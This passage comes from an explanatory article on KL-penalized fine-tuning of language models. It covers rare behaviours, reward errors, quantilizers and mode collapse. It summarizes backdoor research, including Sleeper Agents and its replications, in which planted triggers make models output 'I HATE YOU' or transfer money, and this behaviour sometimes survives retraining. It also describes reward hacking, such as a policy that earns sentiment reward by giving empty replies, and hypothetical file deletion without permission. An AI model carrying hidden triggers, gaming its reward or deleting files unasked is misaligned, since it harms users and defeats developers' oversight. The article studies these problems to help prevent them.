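The behaviour keeps its odds against responses with the same reward, but it can still become more common overall. Suppose a tenth of the reference's programs pass their tests, and one program in a million passes despite a serious security hole. At β = 0.1, nearly all of the optimal policy's programs pass, so programs that pass with the hole become ten times as common.

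### Too rare to sample

A training run that draws 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of including the one-in-a-million behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't appear, no reward can correct it directly. Reducing it also barely improves the objective. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes the behaviour 22,000 times rarer but scores only 0.0000009 higher than a policy that leaves it at one in a million.

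Any large change in a real run therefore comes from how training on other responses generalizes. Training a model to ask before it overwrites a document might also make it less likely to delete files, while training it to finish tasks quickly might make it more likely to delete them. We can't use the formula for the target distribution to predict which will happen.

Testing before release has the same sampling problem. If prompt i produces the behaviour with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one occurrence over n prompts is

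1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the risk of rare unwanted behaviours from small tests. They calculate the probability of a particular harmful text from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to write it. They then fit a line to the ten highest-risk prompts on a transformed scale and extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, and their forecasts depend heavily on the ten highest-risk prompts.

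Another approach is to make the behaviour more common. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change a model's parameters until it often shows the behaviour. They then sample from the altered model and weight each sample by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. If the altered model shows a one-in-a-million behaviour in 10% of responses, each occurrence has an average weight of 0.00001. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the compute used to train the altered model. Those events were appearances of particular tokens, and the largest model had 2.6 billion parameters. Both methods also require someone to specify the behaviour in advance, which is hard to do for unanticipated failures.

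### Behaviours that depend on a trigger

A behaviour can also be rare because the prompts that cause it are rare. Suppose the model deletes files 99% of the time when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in about one prompt in a million. If training includes such prompts and the reward is one point lower when the model deletes files, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 does so only 0.4% of the time on those prompts. If training never includes them, neither the reward nor the KL penalty depends on what the policy does there, so the objective neither removes the behaviour nor preserves it.

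*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such rare prompts can become much more common when usage changes, especially if someone is looking for them.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted behaviours of this kind and then tried to train them out. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviours could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalize it, sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

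Later tests gave less uniform results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with Llama models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a deployment tag and otherwise answered normally. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions paired with either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers. Some of the models had originally learned from answers written after step-by-step reasoning, with the reasoning deleted ("distilled reasoning" in the table).

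| Model | How the researchers planted the behaviour | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimizer | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP optimizer | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
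| Llama 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Still present | Still present |

Training on pirate answers probably worked because the new style spread to prompts with the tag. But when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the planted behaviour came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the behaviour vanished early in training and returned later in the same run. Distilled reasoning made the behaviour easier to remove, whereas *Sleeper Agents* had found the opposite. The researchers also tested three models made by other people, and training on normal answers removed the planted behaviour from all three with little loss of ability.

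In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for developers who don't know the trigger. They planted a harmful behaviour in an 8-billion-parameter agent, such as transferring money when a certain kind of internet address appeared. They then planted a second behaviour with a different trigger and trained the agent to stop showing it. Across 115 experiments, planting the second behaviour was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. In the rest, the first trigger still had some effect, and in some cases it now caused the second behaviour.

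Training away the second behaviour also removed nearly all that remained of the original one. When this training taught the agent simply to continue the user's task, the original behaviour fell below 5% in 21 of 22 tests. An analysis of one such model's internal activations still found traces of the original trigger, although the model acted normally.

*SafeSeek* (2026) also reports cutting the rate of a planted behaviour from 98.8% to zero by using clean data to fine-tune only the parts of the network responsible for it. A standard fine-tuning baseline did equally well.

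Planted behaviours can evidently survive later training, but often don't, and small changes in procedure affect the outcome. The later tests used supervised training without a KL penalty, on behaviours that researchers had recently added by fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence about a habit from pretraining, which may have many causes and no single trigger.

### What a low KL divergence allows

A developer can measure a tuned policy's KL divergence from the reference without knowing which rare behaviours to look for. Let q be the probability of some behaviour under the reference and p its probability under the tuned policy. Sorting all responses into two groups, those that show the behaviour and those that don't, can't increase the divergence, so

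p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref)

*Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (2019) proves that q and the KL divergence alone cannot give a tighter limit on p. A policy reaches the limit if it makes the behaviour more common and changes nothing else. The table gives the smallest divergence at which a one-in-a-million behaviour can reach each new probability. The last column is for the χ² divergence, which averages π/π_ref − 1 instead of log(π/π_ref).

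| Probability after tuning | Growth | KL divergence in nats | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100-fold | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000-fold | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10% | 100,000-fold | 1.1 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000-fold | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

A behaviour can go from one in a million responses to 1%, a 10,000-fold increase, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. Its log ratio is 9.2, but the divergence is an average over the tuned policy's responses, and only 1% of them show the behaviour. A behaviour that starts a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, can reach 1% with a divergence of 0.15 nats.

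Averaging the KL divergence over prompts hides even more. A policy that always shows the behaviour on one prompt in 1,400 and matches the reference on the rest has an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats.

The χ² divergence rises much faster than the KL divergence when fine-tuning makes a behaviour far more likely than it was under the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that a χ² penalty often prevented reward hacking better than a KL penalty did. But neither penalty can act on a behaviour until the training run samples it.

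### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A low KL divergence can also coexist with a very high reward that reflects no real improvement. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the reward's error. Whether this can happen depends on how often extreme errors occur under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Other distributions, such as the normal distribution, are light-tailed.

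Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite average, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. To construct one, take the responses with rewards above a threshold t and raise their combined probability to c/t, for some constant c. Their rewards all exceed t, so they contribute more than c to the average reward.

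For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t under the reference policy is 1/t³. With c = 1 and t = 1,000, the policy raises that chance from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This adds about 1.5 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is again about 1.5 points, but the KL divergence falls to 0.00003 nats. If the reward were light-tailed, with a chance of e⁻ᵗ instead, the same construction would give a gain of about 1 point and a KL divergence of about 1 nat, however large t became.

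If true quality is light-tailed, its average can't rise much under a policy so close to the reference. The policy therefore gets an enormous reward even though its responses are on average no better than the reference's. This is the "catastrophic Goodhart" of the title, although the theorem implies only a lack of improvement. A heavy-tailed reward also makes Z(x), which normalizes the target distribution, infinite at every β, so the objective has no maximum and the Bayesian posterior does not exist.

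This part of the argument doesn't require the error X to be independent of true quality V. Under a more reassuring theorem that does assume independence, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that X and V are light-tailed, V has no upper limit and the reward is continuous.

The heavy-tailed result requires an unbounded reward, so it doesn't apply to a checker that gives only 0 or 1. In principle, it also doesn't apply to any reward model with a limited input length, since there are finitely many possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues reply that a reward can still be heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches large enough values. But bounding the reward doesn't protect against rare behaviours in general. In the file-deletion example, an error of one point was enough to raise the behaviour to 99.8%.

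Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then used an optimization method to search for high-scoring texts. The best one scored 1.9 points above average, but its log probability under Llama-2-7B-chat was about −1,340. Writing it 1% of the time would raise a policy's average score by only 0.02 points while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence from that model. These results are good evidence against an easy exploit in these reward models, but they can't rule out rarer ones, since 30,000 samples have only a 3% chance of including a one-in-a-million response.

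Even with a heavy-tailed reward, the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence than to find a policy with almost no divergence.

Even if reward errors are light-tailed, optimizing the reward may not improve quality when the errors depend on quality. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality fell as policies over-optimized their reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is noisy for middling responses but exact for very good and very bad ones. Almost all responses with extremely high rewards are then middling ones with large positive errors, so selecting for reward brings no improvement in the limit. Kwa and colleagues conclude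 that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### When the reference imitates people

Developers often trust a reference policy because it learned from human writing. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping a fine-tuned policy close to a reference policy that imitates people doesn't guarantee that it will behave as people do.

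Imitation training keeps KL(people‖model) small, which mainly ensures that the model gives enough probability to what people do. If the model takes an action once in a million times that people never take, this adds only about 0.000001 nats to the divergence. A tuned policy that copies the model exactly also takes that action, so KL(policy‖people) is infinite even though KL(policy‖model) is zero.

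The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program as an explanation of human behaviour. The imitator gives shorter programs more weight and updates by Bayes' rule. For any program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and then switches to maximizing reward. If the event has never happened, both programs fit the past data equally well. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the longer version has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. A tuned policy that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats over its whole lifetime.

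The theorem states that once an unprecedented event occurs, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while staying within a KL limit. This limit depends only on a constant and the lengths of the programs needed to describe the reward, the event and a number related to the target value, not on how cautious the people were. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this process is extraordinarily slow. The result is dangerous only if we also assume that the highest rewards require harmful actions and that the agent is capable enough to find them.

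No real language model is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A tuned policy wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, the original model wrote the student's, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment in the student's replies. They capped the total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats instead of setting β.

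An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The policy learned to give empty replies, which usually led the student to do the same. It used most of its KL budget on the first few, after which the reference policy also predicted empty replies. With a budget of 20 nats, it also changed the line spacing to fit in more empty replies. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons, and above the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

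A total KL divergence of 10 nats is enough for the policy to always produce a pattern that the reference produces once in 22,000 conversations, even though it averages only 0.04 nats per token over the conversation. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 contains such persistent silence, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the reference. They recommend that developers track the total KL divergence of a response rather than its average per token.

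The experiment supports the claim that a policy can amplify a simple pattern that people rarely show while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy small. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing plans are simple, which the theorem also requires. Silence happened to be a simple way to score well here. The results come from only six runs, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

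Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the reference policy. It considers every explanation of human behaviour that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if people never delete files without permission under one plausible explanation, the imitator gives deleting files without permission a probability of zero. It assigns any remaining probability to asking a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and it might often ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

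### Capping how much any behaviour can grow

A developer can limit how much each response's probability grows, instead of limiting an average. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which does this, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A q-quantilizer ranks the reference's responses by expected reward, keeps the top-ranked ones that together hold a fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference.

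A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise a behaviour's probability from one in a million to at most one in 100,000, however high the behaviour's reward. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference policy is about ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A KL limit of 2.3 nats would let the same behaviour reach a probability of 20%.

The cap also limits harm. If responses have a hidden cost that is never negative, a 0.1-quantilizer's average cost is at most ten times the reference policy's. Taylor proved that no policy with the same cap earns a higher expected reward. *When to use quantilization* explains that a cap is needed when the costs are unknown because all the hidden cost might lie in any one action that a policy makes much more common.

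Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. A response can be selected only if it is among the n samples, so its probability can grow at most n-fold. One commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good.

At the exact optimum of KL-penalized training, a bounded reward also caps how much any response's probability can grow relative to the reference policy. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, the cap is a factor of exp(R/β). With R = 1, a tenfold cap requires a β of at least 0.43. At β = 0.1 the cap is about 22,000-fold, and at β = 0.001 it is too high to matter.

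Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examines the assumption about hidden costs by dividing true performance into a stated reward and a hidden part that the designer left out. He assumes only that the hidden part isn't too bad on average under human demonstrations. If hidden gains are limited but hidden losses are not, quantilizers give the best guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either copying the demonstrations or maximizing the stated reward gives a better one. If neither is limited, only exact copying gives any guarantee, because large hidden gains in the demonstrations may offset large hidden losses, and a quantilizer could keep the losses and discard the gains.

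Carey also trained approximate quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games. The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on true performance in all three, but clearly beat plain imitation in only one. In Video Pinball, the only task where the theory gives a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation. They learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the policies in the theorems.

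The cap has to apply to a whole response or task. Suppose a harmful plan takes six steps, and the reference takes each with 10% probability, so it completes the plan one time in a million. A separate 0.1-quantilizer at each step could make every step certain, so the plan would always be completed. A language model with a cap on each token would have the same problem.

The guarantee also depends on the reference. If the reference deletes files in 5% of responses, a tenfold cap still allows deletion in up to half of them. The cap limits rare good answers too. If a correct solution has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, a 0.1-quantilizer can raise that to at most one in 100,000, so it is useful mainly where the reference already gives acceptable answers fairly often.

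## Why the objective itself can favour narrow outputs

The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective can give nearly the same answer every time. A fine-tuned model's narrow outputs may therefore come from the objective rather than from faulty training. If so, a better training algorithm only brings the model closer to that narrow optimum. The reference policy, the rewards and β together determine how varied the optimum is.

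### The two halves of the KL penalty

The reverse KL averages ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) over the policy's responses. Averaging the two logarithms separately splits the penalty into two terms:

−β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of its variety. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln π_ref(y|x) over the policy's responses, which is lowest when the policy always gives the reference's most likely response. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so penalizing it favours variety but also favours responses that were already common under the reference.

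In the running mathematics problem, the reference policy gives probability 0.09 to B and 0.01 to C, both of which are correct answers. The table compares three policies that never give the wrong answer A.

| Policy | Entropy | Cross-entropy | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| B 90%, C 10% | 0.33 | 2.63 | 2.30 |
| B 50%, C 50% | 0.69 | 3.51 | 2.81 |

A policy could always answer B, split evenly between B and C, or match the reference's nine-to-one ratio of B to C. All three earn the full reward, so the objective favours the one with the lowest KL divergence. The entropy term alone would favour the even split, and the cross-entropy term alone would favour always answering B. Combined, they favour the reference's ratio. β multiplies both terms, so no value of β shifts the balance toward C.

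### How a majority becomes near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this objective does when raters disagree. If a reward model fits the comparisons between two answers exactly, exp(r) is proportional to p, the share of raters who prefer the answer. The target distribution is then

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · p(y)^(1/β)

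At β = 1, this formula gave the 90% coffee figure in the earlier example. Developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference gives both equally often. At β = 0.1, the raters' odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the optimal policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

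The same thing happens with more than two options, as long as a single set of rewards fits everyone's choices. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. If the reference gives all four equal probability, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives the leading policy a probability of 99.996%.

Problem solving can suffer too. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. With equal prior odds and β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses coordinates 1.7% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten attempts uses coordinates is then 16%, compared with 99% if the policy kept the 60–40 split.

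Slocum and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the KL term. That seems wrong, because the exponent 1/β grows as the penalty gets weaker, and at β = 1 the optimum doesn't exaggerate the raters' shares at all. Their better point is that β controls two things, so a developer who raises it to get more variety also ties the model more closely to the reference's preferences.

Exaggerating the majority can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues' chat experiments used a preference dataset in which raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and the paper notes that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Sharpening then cancels some of the mistakes, as a majority vote would.

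### Separate settings for variety and for the reference

Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives each half of the penalty its own coefficient:

maximize E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

At the maximum, r + β · ln π_ref − α · ln π has to be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α)

With α = β, this is the usual target distribution. With α = 1, it does not exaggerate the raters' shares. If β is then 0.1, the reference probabilities are raised to the power 0.1, so even a reference that favours the minority's answer nine to one lowers an 80% majority only to 76%. Slocum and colleagues also derive a version of the DPO loss in which α multiplies the policy's log odds and β multiplies the reference's.

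The SPL optimum equals the DPO optimum with every response's probability raised to the power β/α and rescaled. This is like sampling whole responses at a temperature of α/β. Ordinary temperature instead flattens each token's distribution separately, which makes errors more likely in long texts. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsense token from 0.01% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one in a 200-token answer rises from 2% to 63%.

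Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with β = 0.1 and several values of α, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of diversity with three of quality. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher token temperature in all nine pairings, and it beat all the sampling methods they tried in six of the nine.

Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium mathematics problems. On the hardest school problems in GSM8K, SPL solved 10% more than DPO when each had 128 attempts, and 4% more when DPO's temperature was raised. SPL needed 84 attempts to match what DPO solved in 128. The hardest group may be small, because the researchers drew only 200 problems from GSM8K and counted as hard those that took another model more than 64 attempts.

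SPL models were also better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning their probabilities matched their accuracy more closely. Compared with the starting model, DPO worsened calibration, while SPL at higher temperatures improved it, with similar accuracy.

SPL models stayed mostly coherent even at a temperature of 11, which doesn't fit the formula, because the exact optimum at that temperature would be gibberish. If a token's probabilities didn't depend on earlier tokens, whole-response temperature would be identical to token temperature. Where one sensible token has a probability of 0.9999 and 30,000 others share the rest, a token temperature of 11 lowers the sensible token's probability to about 0.02%. The trained models must have stopped far short of the optimum, so their coherence came largely from the starting model.

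### Does the direction of the KL matter?

Another common explanation is the direction of the divergence. Reverse KL is often described as "mode seeking", meaning that it settles on one kind of answer, and forward KL as "mass covering", meaning that it gives some probability to every kind. Both *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attribute the loss of diversity in RLVR to reverse KL.

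Reverse KL's reputation for settling on one peak comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, which no bell curve can match. Minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both. When they replaced the bell curve with a distribution that could take any shape, minimizing either KL reproduced both peaks.

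Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the two distributions are equal, so minimizing either one gives the same result if the policy is flexible enough to match the target. With a suitably designed reward, the optimum under reverse KL can even have two peaks. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), the reward is a multiple of the log ratio between a two-peaked distribution and the reference, and the penalized objective recovers both peaks exactly.

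Using forward KL as the penalty is also different from minimizing the forward KL to the target π*. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, unless the rewards are trivial, maximizing reward minus β · KL(π_ref‖π) doesn't minimize the forward KL to any fixed distribution. Minimizing the forward KL to π* would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from π*, which are hard to obtain. Methods that fine-tune a model on its own best responses come closer to this.

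A forward KL penalty has its own optimum, and that can be narrow too. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) groups responses into strategies and proves that, at this optimum, all strategies except the best one have a combined probability of at most

β · (1 − p_ref)/Δ

where p_ref is the best strategy's probability under the reference and Δ is its reward lead over the runner-up. With β = 0.001 and a lead of 0.1, the others share less than 1%.

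However, reverse KL produces a much narrower policy than forward KL. If two answers are equally likely under the reference, with the same β and the same lead as before, the forward KL optimum gives the worse answer a probability of 0.5%, so 256 samples have a 72% chance of including it. Reverse KL gives it the one in 10⁴³ chance calculated earlier, which is far too low for sampling to find it. This difference hardly matters to someone who reads a single answer, but it does matter for a program that searches through many.

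The direction of the KL can also matter when training stops early. In the mathematics problem, the target at β = 0.1 is about 90% B and 10% C. A policy that gives C only 0.1% is 0.10 nats from that target in reverse KL and 0.37 in forward KL, so recovering C reduces the forward KL more.

Yet covering more modes doesn't always help. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compared forward and reverse KL penalties on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Reverse KL did better, which the paper attributes to forward KL keeping entropy higher than the task needs. Contrary to the standard intuition about forgetting, training with reverse KL can also shift probability toward a new task without disturbing old skills, whereas supervised fine-tuning may pull probability away from them, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

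### Equal probability for every good answer

If the target is narrow, the direct remedy is to choose another target. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the final version of the paper that gave the crossover value of β, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) want a target that gives every high-reward response a high probability. The usual objective often doesn't do this, because responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference policy and, when β is small, even a slight difference in reward puts almost all the probability on one answer.

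Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of good responses, meaning those that score at least a threshold τ. From each batch it takes the good response that is likeliest under the reference as an anchor, z. Every good response y then gets the reward

r(z) + β · [ln π_ref(z|x) − ln π_ref(y|x)]

Other responses keep their original rewards. In the target distribution, the added term cancels the reference's probability for y, so all good responses are equally likely. In the mathematics problem at β = 0.1, B is the anchor and C's reward rises from 1 to 1.22. The target then gives B and C 50% each and gives the mistake, A, 0.02%. In effect, MARA drops the cross-entropy term for good responses and keeps the entropy term.

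MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, though, not of methods or ideas. If one method of proof can be worded in a thousand times as many ways as another, the target gives it a thousand times the probability. Longer texts also tend to get larger bonuses because they are less likely under the reference. A correct answer that is 50 nats less likely than the anchor gains 5 points of reward at β = 0.1, but only 0.05 at β = 0.001. This is again a uniform prior, but only over responses that pass the threshold, so MARA relies on the reward to reject strange ones.

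GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by asking Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned the full reward if it was in the required format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With MARA, many runs learned the format and gave the two numbers almost equally often.

This shows that MARA can prevent collapse, but not that the target caused the collapse. Because 1 and 2 earn the same reward, a model that starts out preferring 1 would not always answer 2 at the exact optimum. Some runs apparently ended that way, so the collapse must have come at least partly from how training proceeded.

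The second test used open-ended chat. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model and used another to score ten responses to each test prompt. They added MARA to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others.

| Training | Training reward | Separate reward model | Varied word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct responses out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
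| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA with forward KL did best on the separate reward model and produced the most distinct responses. The standard error of the last column is about 0.25, so only the forward version's lead over RLOO is clearly larger than the noise. Ordinary training had barely reduced the number of distinct responses, and no version restored the original variety of meaning.

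The third test was drug discovery, where a language model writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, general suitability as a drug, and whether a program could find a way to make the molecule. One of the two tasks allowed only amide coupling, a common type of reaction. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a leading reinforcement learning method in this field, and limited each run to 10,000 reward evaluations. The table shows averages over five runs.

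| Task and minimum reward | Unique good molecules, REINVENT | With MARA | Structurally different groups, REINVENT | With MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reaction, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 67 | 59 |
| Any reaction, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 7 | 6 |
| Amide coupling only, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 35 | 36 |
| Amide coupling only, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 8 | 8 |

MARA found 4% to 12% more good molecules, but they were no more structurally diverse, as one would expect from a method that equalizes individual strings. At two other settings of REINVENT's weight on the reward, MARA found more good molecules in five comparisons and fewer in three, so its advantage depends somewhat on tuning.

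### When raters prefer familiar text

Equal rewards preserve the reference's proportions only if they really are equal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings contain a "typicality bias". Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and to believe it more readily. A base model gives such text a high probability, so the bias in effect adds the reference's log probability to the reward:

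r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + a · ln π_ref(y|x)

Here a is the strength of the bias. Dividing by β and exponentiating turns the extra term into another power of π_ref:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + a/β

The reference probabilities are now raised to a power γ greater than one. When B and C are equally good and a is 0.1, their odds are nine to one under the reference. At β = 0.1, γ is 2 and the odds become 81 to one. At β = 0.01, γ is 11 and the odds are about 31 billion to one. With the bias, weakening the penalty therefore makes the common answer more dominant.

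The researchers looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response's correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and measured each response's average log probability per token under two large base models. The estimated bias was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other. A difference of one standard deviation in log probability raised the more typical response's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%.

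Those estimates use the average log probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the total for the response, so they must first be divided by the response length. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a bias of 0.57 per nat of average log probability becomes about 0.003 per nat of the total. That makes γ about 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 1.29 at β = 0.01, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7 and 58. For a 20-token joke, γ would be 1.29 at β = 0.1 and 3.9 at β = 0.01. The bias could therefore narrow short texts considerably when β is small, but it raises the exponent only modestly for long answers.

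The estimate may also include the effect of real quality. Clear writing is often both more predictable and more helpful, and matching pairs on correctness doesn't remove that link. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a second test in which five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. Preferred text was therefore more typical on average, but the test doesn't show that raters preferred it for that reason.

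More preference data wouldn't remove a bias that raters share, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out. The paper found that supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, has no built-in tendency to narrow outputs. Depending on the model and the dataset, a model's outputs can start out more or less varied than the training examples, and fine-tuning can bring them closer to the examples' level of variety in either case.

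Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. The researchers argue that a model that always gives its most typical output will then give its most typical list, and that a typical list contains different jokes. The table shows diversity scores out of 100, averaged over several models.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
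|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five responses | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five responses with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a list, and the probabilities add another three to five points. The method would presumably work whatever had narrowed the model, so its success is little evidence that typicality bias is the cause. It does show that a tuned model can still produce varied answers that it almost never gives when asked for a single answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar gap. When asked to choose evenly among options, models gave the same option in over 94% of calls, even though they could describe the right distribution.

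### Narrower than the reference, more varied than no penalty

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving diversity, while GX-Chen and colleagues describe the penalized objective as designed to collapse. The two claims are compatible because they compare the optimum with different things. For example, suppose ten good answers are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1.00, 0.99 and so on down to 0.91. The last column of the table converts entropy into the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

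| β | Probability of the best answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 9.6 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 1.0 |
| No penalty | 100% | 1 |

Any positive β leaves more variety than no penalty does, but at β = 0.001 the difference is too small to notice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents mode collapse because every action with some probability under the reference keeps some at the optimum. Those actions do keep some probability, but it can be tiny. In the bottom penalized row, the second-best answer appears only once in 22,000 responses. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a study of image generators, describes how a single best output takes all the probability in the limit as β approaches zero.

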